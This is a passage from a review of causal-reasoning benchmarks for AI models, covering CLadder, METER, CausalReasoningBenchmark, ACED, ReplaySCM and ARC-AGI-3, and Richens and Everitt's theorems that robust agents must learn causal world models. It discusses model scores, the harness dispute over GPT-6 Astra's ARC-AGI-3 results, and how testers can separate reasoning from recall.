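On average across the ten models, code helped most with questions about whether a result carries over to other populations or times, raising scores from 17 to 30 per cent. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the two models that did best with code, gained most on confounding, rising from 17 to 47 per cent and from 41 to 62 per cent respectively. This suggests that the models' trouble was partly with arithmetic, since few people could find Simpson's paradox by reading a list of 500 patients either. Mistral-7B did worse with code because its programs often failed. No model reached 20 per cent on counterfactual questions, with or without code.

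o4-mini fell from 61 per cent on the easiest versions to 18 on the hardest when it read the data directly, and from 57 to 33 with code. Some of this may come from the marking. In the Simpson's paradox challenge, for instance, full marks require a model to identify the confounder and explain that the overall figures mislead, and the easiest version practically dictates that answer. Still, people who ask for advice rarely know what to warn the adviser about, so the hardest versions are the most realistic. All ten models in the experiment date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

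### Designing a study

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.3, on professional research work. The test used 174 questions with real data from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. The model had to decide how the data could answer each question, a step called identification, and then calculate the effect.

One of the questions is whether winning a seat in a Japanese election helps a politician win the next time. Comparing all winners with all losers wouldn't answer this, because the winners may simply be better candidates. But candidates who only just won are probably much like candidates who only just lost, so a jump in later success at the threshold between them estimates the effect of winning. This strategy is called regression discontinuity.

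GPT-5.3 named the right strategy in 81.0 per cent of cases but got the full specification right in only 37.9 per cent. The full specification also includes the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and the exact effect that the strategy measures. The model's most common error, made 42 times, was leaving out variables it should have adjusted for.

The most interesting failure was on a question about how the share of sisters among a man's siblings affects his attitudes to women's rights. The published study used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrumental variable. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and the outcome but did not find this natural experiment in the data, a step that takes some imagination.

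Other errors look less serious. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the effect a "local average treatment effect", where Sawarni and colleagues wanted "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the first term for effects at a threshold, so the difference may be one of terminology. In another 24 cases, all from one textbook dataset about home visits to infants, the model treated the study as a randomised trial, although the description did not mention one. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the error. But the original programme was a randomised trial, which researchers later turned into an exercise by removing some of the families, so GPT-5.3 may have drawn on the real study in its training data.

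The final estimates were better than the specifications. They fell within the reference study's margin of error in 83.3 per cent of cases, and only two of the 174 clearly pointed in the wrong direction. Sawarni and colleagues accept just one specification for each question but acknowledge that others might be defensible, so the score of 38 per cent probably understates how often GPT-5.3 produced a sound plan. But the papers were public, so it may have memorised some of the strategies.

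### Three questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests causal reading without statistics. Each of its 4,145 passages comes with three multiple-choice questions. One passage describes a man with a blocked artery who waited four hours for treatment while his heart muscle died. The questions are about what cut off the blood supply to his heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first examination. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get about 20 per cent right.

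| | Cause (%) | Intervention (%) | Counterfactual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |

The best models nearly match people at finding a stated cause but fall well behind them on counterfactuals. When Li and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Pro worked examples first, its counterfactual score rose to 77.5 per cent, still far below the human figure. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have since had successors.

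Models do not always find higher rungs of the ladder harder. The five small models that Yu and Zhou tested on CLadder averaged 51 per cent on association questions, 62 per cent on interventions and 56 per cent on counterfactuals, so the lowest rung was the hardest. This differs from METER because the two tests ask different kinds of question at that rung. METER's first question mostly tests reading, because the passage states or implies the cause, whereas an association question in CLadder requires a calculation with probabilities.

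METER's wrong options also test whether a model keeps to the passage, which is separate from causal reasoning. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on counterfactual questions were statements that the passage did not support. For instance, an option might say that reopening the artery halves the risk of death. A model that picks it has gone beyond the text, but may have drawn on medical knowledge that a doctor would welcome. Li and colleagues regard such answers as unfaithful to the context, a standard that suits reading a case report but not treating a patient. This standard also helps to explain the gap between models and people, since people who lack the medical knowledge are less likely to be drawn to these options.

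### Telling reasoning from recall

These scores alone don't show how a model reached its answers. Researchers usually test this by changing a question so that a remembered answer would differ from a calculated one. The freckles question can be changed in several such ways.

| Change | New version | Correct answer | Answer from familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Do the drugs increase freckles? | No | No |
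| Rename the variables | Does X₁ increase X₂? | No | None |
| Use invented words | Does blenking increase glimpiness? | No | None |
| Reverse a familiar cause | Does smoking increase lung cancer, given the same figures? | No | Yes |
| Change one premise | 35% of assigned patients have freckles, not 29% | Yes | No |
| Ask by another route | Would *not* taking the drugs increase freckles? | Yes | No |

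Changing the premise makes the effect (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.41, or about +0.12, so the answer flips even though the story is as implausible as before. The question with the reversed cause needs an instruction to accept the figures as given, because a sensible person who read that smoking does not increase lung cancer would otherwise suspect them.

Du and colleagues gave models data about a drink, varying its name ("HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar") and whether the data showed it to be good or bad for people's health. Across the four combinations, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always judged the drink by its name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, ignoring both the name and the data. Each model therefore got two of the four right, just as a program that overlooks the changed word in a Winograd schema gets half of its answers right.

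Yu and Zhou tested renaming on a larger scale. Their method, Caliper, replaces words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder with symbols and leaves the numbers alone. On intervention questions, the average score of nine large models fell from 64.2 to 57.5 per cent. The effect was greatest where people have strong expectations. In an analysis of five smaller models, renaming lowered scores by 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but raised them by 9 on stories about water. These models' scores clearly depended partly on the words.

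Yu and Zhou's experiment does not fully support their conclusion that there is little evidence of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. The large models had to answer with a single word, and few people could do the freckles calculation without working it out first. When Yu and Zhou let DeepSeek-R1 reason at length, renaming lowered its score on CLadder by 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B, got 72 per cent of the renamed questions right after seeing five worked examples, compared with 64 per cent of the original questions without examples.

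The renaming also damaged some questions. One gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who "drink coffee" and for people who don't, and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. Caliper changed the final question to "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" but left "drink coffee" in the earlier sentences, so a reader has to guess that X₂ means drinking. Yu and Zhou admit that some sentences became slightly ungrammatical, but argue that this can't be the main cause of the lower scores, because renaming made no difference on a part of CLadder that already uses invented words. However, the models were already scoring close to chance there, so their scores had little room to fall. Those low scores are probably better evidence for Yu and Zhou's conclusion than the effect of renaming, because the questions with invented words were grammatical.

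Caliper's largest drops come from two other tests and are harder to accept. After renaming, the nine large models fell from 91.6 to 62.0 per cent on CRASS, a set of everyday counterfactual questions, and from 81.1 to 63.0 on e-CARE, which is about everyday causes and effects. Renaming works as a control only if the question contains everything needed for the answer, and these tests rely on what the reader knows about the world instead of supplying a diagram and numbers. We can say what would have happened if a vase that broke on a stone floor had landed on a pillow. Once the vase, floor and pillow are renamed X₁, X₂ and X₃, nobody can answer the question.

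Yu and Zhou tested mostly models with publicly available weights, and even the newest in their main comparison, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, are no longer among the leading systems. Nobody can infer from these results how the best models of late 2026 would do on the same questions if given time to reason.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, developed a check called double counterfactual consistency, which tests whether a model can carry out an intervention and predict a counterfactual by comparing the model's own answers. The check needs no answer key, so testers can apply it to new questions without first calculating the solutions. Discarding inconsistent answers also improved performance on reasoning tasks. Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, since a model can be wrong in the same way twice. In the experiments by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-3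 produced quite different causal diagrams for the same variables depending on whether it was asked "Does X cause Y?" or whether the two were "causally related".

### Causal mistakes that people make

METER's questions are about short passages that clearly state the evidence, so the human scores on it don't show that people rarely misjudge causes in general. CausalPitfalls and CausalReasoningBenchmark don't include scores for ordinary people, but Du and colleagues say that people without statistical training often fall into the traps that CausalPitfalls tests.

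People with training also get such questions wrong, if Du and colleagues are right about one of their examples. They gave language models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether these revealed a bias in favour of men. Every model they tested either attributed the difference in success rates to gender or wrongly suggested Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues, following a textbook by the statistician Rafael Irizarry, answer that women had not applied more often in the most competitive fields and that no single field showed a statistically significant difference. But the paper that first analysed these figures, published by Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers in a leading scientific journal in 2015, is titled *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*. The models may have got the idea from that paper. The answer Du and colleagues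 give is also open to dispute, because a small bias across all fields could fail to show up clearly in any one of them.

Some mistakes of older models resemble human ones. Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers, and it said the metal. When they told it that this is "what most people say, but in reality", it completed the sentence correctly. The added words only hint at a trick question, and people respond to such hints too. GPT-4 answered all of their questions about weight correctly without a hint.

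Zhao and colleagues describe a more systematic bias. GPT models tended to infer causes where there were none, possibly because writers use words such as "therefore" when one event causes another but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models had the opposite bias and often did not infer a cause when the text gave enough evidence for one. Two models with the same score may need opposite corrections, and an average over all models would hide the difference.

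### Whether anyone can still test the parrot charge

Taken literally, the conjecture of Zečević and colleagues is that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the relevant causal fact was in its training data. GPT-4's answers about Quabs and Blaongs are evidence against this literal version, as are o4-mini's scores on simulated datasets, whose results no text had reported.

Defenders of the conjecture could reply that the training data contained similar problems and that the model learned the pattern. Zečević and colleagues come close to this reply when they suggest treating GPT-4 as a version of GPT-3 with extra training on their own questions. The conjecture then risks explaining every possible result, because something in a model's training will resemble whatever it gets right. To keep the claim testable, its defenders have to specify beforehand how different a question must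 be from the training data for a correct answer to no longer count as recall.

A fair test could adapt CLadder's method. After the model's training had ended, a program would generate new causal diagrams and numbers and write grammatical questions about them, using both familiar and invented words. In half of the familiar versions, the correct answer would contradict what people expect. The model would have time to reason, and the testers would score each rung separately. If the model did equally well with both kinds of words, scored close to 100 per cent, and changed its answer whenever a changed number required it, it could not be reciting causal facts. If it did well only when the correct answer was also the expected one, the test would not rule out recitation. Published experiments have used parts of this design, but none has combined them to test a leading model of late 2026.

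Part of the criticism from Zečević and colleagues is the suggestion that knowledge from reading is not understanding. Even a perfect score would not answer this objection, because it concerns where the knowledge came from rather than what a system can do with it. The same objection would apply to a student who learned about confounders from a textbook and then used the idea correctly in a new study.

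## Testing whether a system can find causes by experiment

Questions in CLadder and METER name the possible cause and the effect, and supply the evidence. People who investigate something for themselves have to choose what to test and gather the evidence. A grower whose harvest has fallen, for example, has to decide whether to vary the water, the light or the fertiliser, and by how much. She then has to judge whether the next harvest changed by more than chance would explain, and whether she knows enough to stop. A system that answers causal questions well may still be bad at planning and interpreting experiments.

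A system that can run experiments gets evidence from the second rung of the ladder of causation, so the causal hierarchy theorem no longer prevents it from learning the effects of interventions. Testers can then measure how well it uses experiments to learn those effects.

### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding causes by experiment. In its main part, an AI agent has to find out why the output of a simulated greenhouse, fish farm, data centre or similar system has dropped, and recommend a repair. The agent can't see the structural causal model behind the simulation, but the researchers can use it to compute the result of any experiment the agent chooses.

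In one greenhouse, the yield is low because irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, while the best setting is 25.6. This deprives the plants of micronutrients and damages their leaves through steps that the agent cannot observe. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and three other controls reduce the yield above a certain dose. Soil moisture and leaf canopy temperature vary with the yield only because all three depend on the planting cohort, a hidden confounder. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

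The agent receives a description of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, and write programs to analyse the results. It has 15 experiments, but testing every control by itself, once up and once down, would take 50, and there are 300 possible pairs of controls. Changing several controls at once takes fewer experiments, but the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. Random variation is less of a problem because, if the units vary independently, the difference between two batch averages has a standard error of √2/20, or about 0.07, of the standard deviation among units.

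The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so irrigation may have no effect in the next greenhouse. An agent that starts with the control most likely to be the cause according to textbooks is likely to waste experiments. The design prevents agents from succeeding by recall, but it also makes the task unlike most real investigations, where background knowledge helps narrow the search. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds where such knowledge helps.

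### How a repair is scored

The researchers run the agent's recommended fix on the hidden model. Let U(a) be the average value of the true objective under fix a, U(∅) its value if nobody changes anything, and a* the best fix that a search program can find with full access to the model. The agent recovers the benefit

B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅))).

The fix passes if B(a) is at least 0.9. If the true objective in the greenhouse were only the yield, the best possible gain would be 350 grams, so the agent would need to gain at least 315 grams. To do that, it would have to choose the right control and roughly the right dose.

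The agent must also explain what was wrong by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that only seem to matter, and saying in which direction each effective control works. The explanation score is the average over these items, and the pass mark is 0.8. A world with a single effective control has three items, so an agent that names the wrong marker scores at most 2/3 and fails. The researchers accept a repair only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

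Averaged over three runs on 54 worlds, GPT-6 Astra made acceptable repairs in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights stayed below 4 per cent. Judged on the fix alone, the three leading models scored 53, 44 and 38 per cent. Newer models already exist, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

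### Questions that somebody has already posed

In another part of ACED, the agent can also run experiments, but it is given a specific question to answer, such as whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96 per cent of these yes-or-no questions correctly with at least one version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with all three versions, yet it found a working repair for only one of the 54 failing systems.

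This contrast suggests that working out what to test is a large part of the difficulty, but the tasks also differ in other ways, since the systems behind the yes-or-no questions have no hidden variables and no doses to adjust. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, got between 62 and 94 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right, depending on the software, so the two abilities don't always go together.

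Chen and colleagues examined attempts at the posed questions with no limit on the number of turns. In about a third of the failed attempts, the agent gave a wrong answer even though it had already produced strong evidence for the right one.

### Nine ways to go wrong

Each failing system hides one of nine causal structures. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which the recommended fix worked.

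| Structure | What makes it difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that merely accompanies the loss looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | The records leave out some units, which distorts the correlations | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The records suggest moving the right control the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
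| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true objective | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
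| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 worlds of each kind. The GPT-6 models attempted six worlds three times each, so a score of 6 per cent means one success in 18 attempts.

The researchers could see where each investigation stopped by grading every experiment as if it were the final recommendation. Most models with publicly available weights tested an effective control by itself in fewer than half of their attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 59 per cent of its attempts, but tested the effective controls in the helpful direction in only 44 per cent. Misleading records, like those that made the invented drug look beneficial, may be part of the reason. GPT-6 Astra tested the effective controls in the helpful direction in 89 per cent of attempts, but tried a working fix in only 50 per cent.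 Its failed answers mostly lacked the right dose or a second control. Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95 per cent of the time, so they had much more trouble finding a fix than recognising one.

An agent can fail a world with competing causes by repairing only one of them. If each cause accounts for half the loss, that repair gives a B of 0.5, and an agent that sees the output improve may stop there. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. Pearl said in 2023 that a program without a causal model could not work out the combined effect of two actions after trying each separately. The competing-cause worlds come close to testing this, but an agent that never looks for the second cause will fail them even if it could have combined the fixes.

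The hidden-subtype worlds resemble the "switch world" described earlier, except that a measurable marker separates those who benefit from those who are harmed. The agent must compare results within each group and recommend treating only the group that benefits. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right rule in three of its 60 attempts, but each time it left out the repair for the other cause. The near-zero scores therefore show only that the models almost never did everything these worlds require, not that they can't find subgroups.

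### A simple script does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a short program to attempt the repairs. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, and tests the top three in both directions. Then it searches for the best dose of the one or two that were most effective. The program fixed 51 per cent of the 54 worlds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. With so few worlds, each figure is uncertain by about seven percentage points, so the two are effectively tied. On the full set of 540 worlds, the program fixed 53 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5 per cent.

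The script uses correlations only to decide what to test and draws its conclusions from the experiments, which is a sensible use of evidence from the lowest rung. It can find a working fix without understanding greenhouses, so a fix by itself is weak evidence of causal reasoning. This is a good reason to mark the explanation as well. The script did badly at explanations and fixed none of the competing-cause or hidden-subtype worlds. It had an advantage over the agents because it kept all its data in memory, while they depended on their notes and on programs that could reread the stored data.

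No people took the test, so ACED can't show whether AI agents investigate worse than people do. Many people might also do badly with 15 experiments and uninformative names. The only human contribution to the evaluation was an annotator's check of 48 steps from the part with posed questions.

### Writing down a model that runs

An agent can repair a system without knowing how most of it works. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can reconstruct an entire causal model. The language models receive tables of results from experiments they did not choose. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the language model has to write a logical formula for every variable that others influence. A program then runs the formulas on the experiments in the tables and on new ones.

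The new experiments matter because different formulas can fit the same results. "Y is 1 if A or B is 1" and "Y is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1" differ only when A and B are both 1. If the tables don't include that case, both formulas fit them perfectly, and an experiment that sets A and B to 1 will show which one is wrong.

The table gives the percentage of systems for which the formulas reproduced every result, old and new.

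| What the model is told about the system | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Symbolic search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal order of the variables | 34 | 29 | 60 |
| Only which variables have no causes in the system | 29 | 16 | 54 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 56 |

GPT-5.4 usually found most of the causal arrows, but even when it was told which variables had no causes, it got the complete set right for only 28 per cent of the systems. The language models could not use tools, so they had to reason in text, while the search program tried formulas systematically. An agent with a computer could write such a program. The models date from early 2026, and newer versions have since been released.

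The models did much better when Batzoglou gave them a correct causal model and asked them to write a different one that fitted the same data, then name an experiment that would distinguish the two. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95 per cent, even with the order hidden. These models can evidently choose a decisive experiment once they have two definite hypotheses. In ACED, the agent also has to come up with the hypotheses.

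### Learning the rules of an unknown game

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games that test exploration. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what its actions do and even what counts as winning. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set, and they left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

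The score depends on how many actions the AI system needs compared with a person. If a typical successful person finished a level in h actions and the system took a actions, the system gets (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for exceptionally short solutions. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually works. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

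Unlike ACED, ARC-AGI-3 has extensive data on human play, from 486 people who tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, which researchers can compare with records of the models' actions.

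When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on private games with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can see and remember and which tools it can use. The standard one is deliberately simple and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra wrote its notes in a compact code of its own, recording objects, rules and plans, including the exact order in which to move parts of a mechanism.

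### The dispute over 99.9 per cent

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9 per cent. For this run it used a harness called the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. OpenAI advertised this figure at the launch and said Astra had reached the test's ceiling.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard harness was unfair to its models, because it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

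ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it tests every company's model in the same way, and believes a future AGI should succeed with it. ARC Prize had also found that harnesses built for particular games could give misleading results. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which manages memory and does not supply strategies for the games.

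The clearest mistake was to compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. With its reasoning kept and its history summarised, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent, even on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Much of Astra's score must therefore come from the model.

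With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence against the stricter version of Gärdenfors's claim about novelty, that AI systems cannot handle cases outside their training. The evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. ARC Prize suspects that models were trained on puzzles like its earlier ones, because Gemini 3 used the colour code from those puzzles without having been told it.

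ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single trial is often enough to answer a question. ACED has hidden confounders, filtered records and variation between units, which may be why Astra played the games almost perfectly but failed most of the repairs.

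### Settings that change the score

How testers run a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Each row of the table shows one model's percentage score before and after a change in the test conditions.

| Model and test | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ACED repairs | Sees the whole history instead of its own notes | 41 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ACED repairs | Has 30 experiments instead of 15 | 17 | 30 |
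| GPT-OSS-120B, ACED decisions and lists | May write programs | 53 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ACED decisions and lists | Software splits planning, coding and interpretation into stages | 77 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ACED decisions and lists | Software splits the work in the same way | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Keeps its reasoning and summarises the history | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ACED repairs | None (a repeat of the same test) | 43 | 22 |

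The "decisions and lists" are harder questions posed to the agents, such as which intervention would speed up diagnosis without causing more false alarms, or which variables affect a given one. Agents had only four turns for them, and Chen and colleagues think some models lost accuracy because writing programs used up turns. Splitting the work into stages helped Claude Opus 5.5 but badly hurt GPT-6 Astra. A tester who used only the staged version of the software would conclude that Astra was poor at causal questions.

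Tools also make comparisons with people harder. In another setup, Astra could run its own programs while playing ARC-AGI-3. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, another to model the guards' patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. Checking predictions is good experimental practice, but the people in the human tests had no computer or notepad.

Ordinary software bugs can also distort results. The program that summarised ACED's data for the agents treated any category named "None" as missing data, so it left that category out of the summaries in 66 of the 70 worlds used for decisions and lists.

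GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by about 20 points when Chen and colleagues repeated its test without changing anything, which is a reason to be cautious about all the smaller differences. The drop had a p-value of 0.003 in their significance test, so chance differences between worlds should rarely produce one that large. Astra's gain from seeing the whole history has a higher p-value, 0.02, and comes from a single run, so several more runs are needed to establish how much memory helps.

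## Working out from behaviour whether a system holds a causal model

A single successful repair, like those in the ACED benchmark, is weak evidence that an agent knows the causes at work. Choosing well under every change to its environment would be much stronger evidence. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that can do this, whatever its design and training, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

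One example is a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't try out random decisions on them. To judge which patients are at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that judged as well as she does after any such change would need the same knowledge.

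The idea appeared before the proof, in a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt point out that Conant and Ashby technically proved only that some optimal regulator follows a fixed rule. Even a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation would count, though it is hardly a model of anything.

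### Three theorems

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision D and receives a utility U, which depends on D and on the environment. The agent chooses D from what it observes by a rule called its policy. The policy's regret is how far its average utility falls below that of the best possible policy. The agent faces distribution shifts (changes in the conditions that produce the data), which Richens and Everitt represent as interventions on the environment. A *local* intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as adding two degrees to every temperature. A *mixture* σ applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with stated probabilities.

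- Theorem 1 is about perfect agents. For almost all tasks, the best policies under all mixtures σ determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly.
- Theorem 2 is about agents whose regret is at most δ under every mixture. Their policies determine an approximate causal model. If P(v | pa) is the true probability that a variable has the value v given its direct causes pa, and P′(v | pa) is the estimate, then |P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ). Here γ(0) = 0, and γ grows linearly with δ when δ is small.
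- Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with a causal model whose probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε can work out policies whose regret grows linearly with ε. This holds for any payoff that depends on the model's variables.

"Almost all" means the same here as in the causal hierarchy theorem, so there are rare exceptions. For example, X might change only how widely Y varies, while the payoff depends only on Y's average.

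The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's choices under interventions contain more information than observations do. It is still surprising that a single decision can reveal how hidden variables affect each other.

### Reading probabilities from guesses

Suppose a machine has a lamp X and a pump Y. A light sensor starts the pump, but unreliably, with P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3. An agent guesses whether the pump is running and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can't see the lamp or the pump, but a tester tells it what someone has done to the machine. The tester doesn't know the two probabilities and wants to find them from the agent's guesses. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through an example with the same probabilities in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

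The tester tells the agent that someone will switch the lamp on, do(X=1), with probability q, and will otherwise stop the pump, do(Y=0). The pump then runs with probability 0.9q. A perfect agent guesses "running" when this probability is above 0.5, so its guess changes at q = 5/9. The tester tries many values of q to find where the guess changes, then calculates 0.5/q = 0.9, the probability that the pump runs when someone switches the lamp on.

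In a second lottery, someone switches the lamp off, do(X=0), with probability r and otherwise starts the pump, do(Y=1). The pump runs with probability 0.3r + (1 − r) = 1 − 0.7r, so the guess changes to "not running" when r passes 5/7. The tester uses this value of r to calculate the probability that the pump runs when the lamp is switched off, which is 1 − 0.5/r = 0.3. Since 0.9 and 0.3 differ, the lamp must affect the pump.

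Now suppose the pump lights the lamp instead, to show that it is running. If the lamp is on half the time, the pump must run 60 per cent of the time to produce the same records. In this case, switching the lamp on or off by hand has no effect on the pump, and the flips change.

| Lottery | If the lamp starts the pump | If the pump lights the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Switch lamp on, or stop pump | Flip at 5/9, which gives 0.9 | Flip at 5/6, which gives 0.6 |
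| Switch lamp off, or start pump | Flip at 5/7, which gives 0.3 | No flip |
| Switch lamp off, or stop pump | No flip | Flip at 5/6, which gives 0.6 |

In the second case, the tester gets 0.6 whether someone switches the lamp on or off, and can conclude that the lamp doesn't affect the pump. This alone doesn't show that the pump affects the lamp. An agent that earns money only for guesses about an unseen pump doesn't need to know anything about the lamp, so the tester would also have to let it see the lamp or pay it for guesses about the lamp. In Richens and Everitt's two-variable example, the payoff depends on both variables, and four flips are enough to show which affects the other.

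The general proof works backwards from the payoff in the same way. Once the tester knows how the lamp affects the pump, they can also use the system's guesses about the pump to work out what affects the lamp, such as a timer, and then what affects the timer.

### Agents that make mistakes

A real agent will not flip at exactly the right point. When the pump runs with probability 0.9q, the two guesses differ in average earnings by |1.8q − 1|. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it can flip anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.61, and the tester's estimate of 0.9 will lie between 0.82 and 1. By the same reasoning, the estimate of 0.3 will lie between 0.22 and 0.36. These ranges are far apart, so the tester can still tell that the lamp affects the pump. With a regret of at most 0.01, the first estimate would be wrong by less than 0.01. But the tester will miss effects about as small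 as the regret.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Even when they allowed agents a regret of 30 per cent of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the researchers calculated the agents' best decisions from the true model instead of training the agents, and chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore tests the method for reading out a model but does not show that training produces agents with one.

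### How demanding the assumptions are

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, because an agent that does well without this information could do equally well with it by ignoring it, so it must have learned the model too. The assumption does make the low-regret condition much easier to meet. If the guesser above weren't told q, it would have to make the same guess at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.9, and its regret couldn't stay low however much causal knowledge it had.

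Outside a laboratory, an agent usually has to detect a change from what it observes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a way to plan in such cases. The agent tracks the probability of each combination of a state and a possible shift. Because the method represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, it shows how useful such a model is, but not how an agent could acquire one.

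The requirement of low regret under all mixtures of local interventions is harder to accept. Someone can set a yes-or-no variable to yes, set it to no, swap its values or leave it alone, so ten such variables give 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, before any mixing. The agent must cope with many combinations that may never occur, and with changes even in variables it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer shifts must still have learned part of the causal model. That seems right, since the lotteries above involve only four interventions and reveal the lamp's effect on the pump, though nothing about a timer that controls the lamp.

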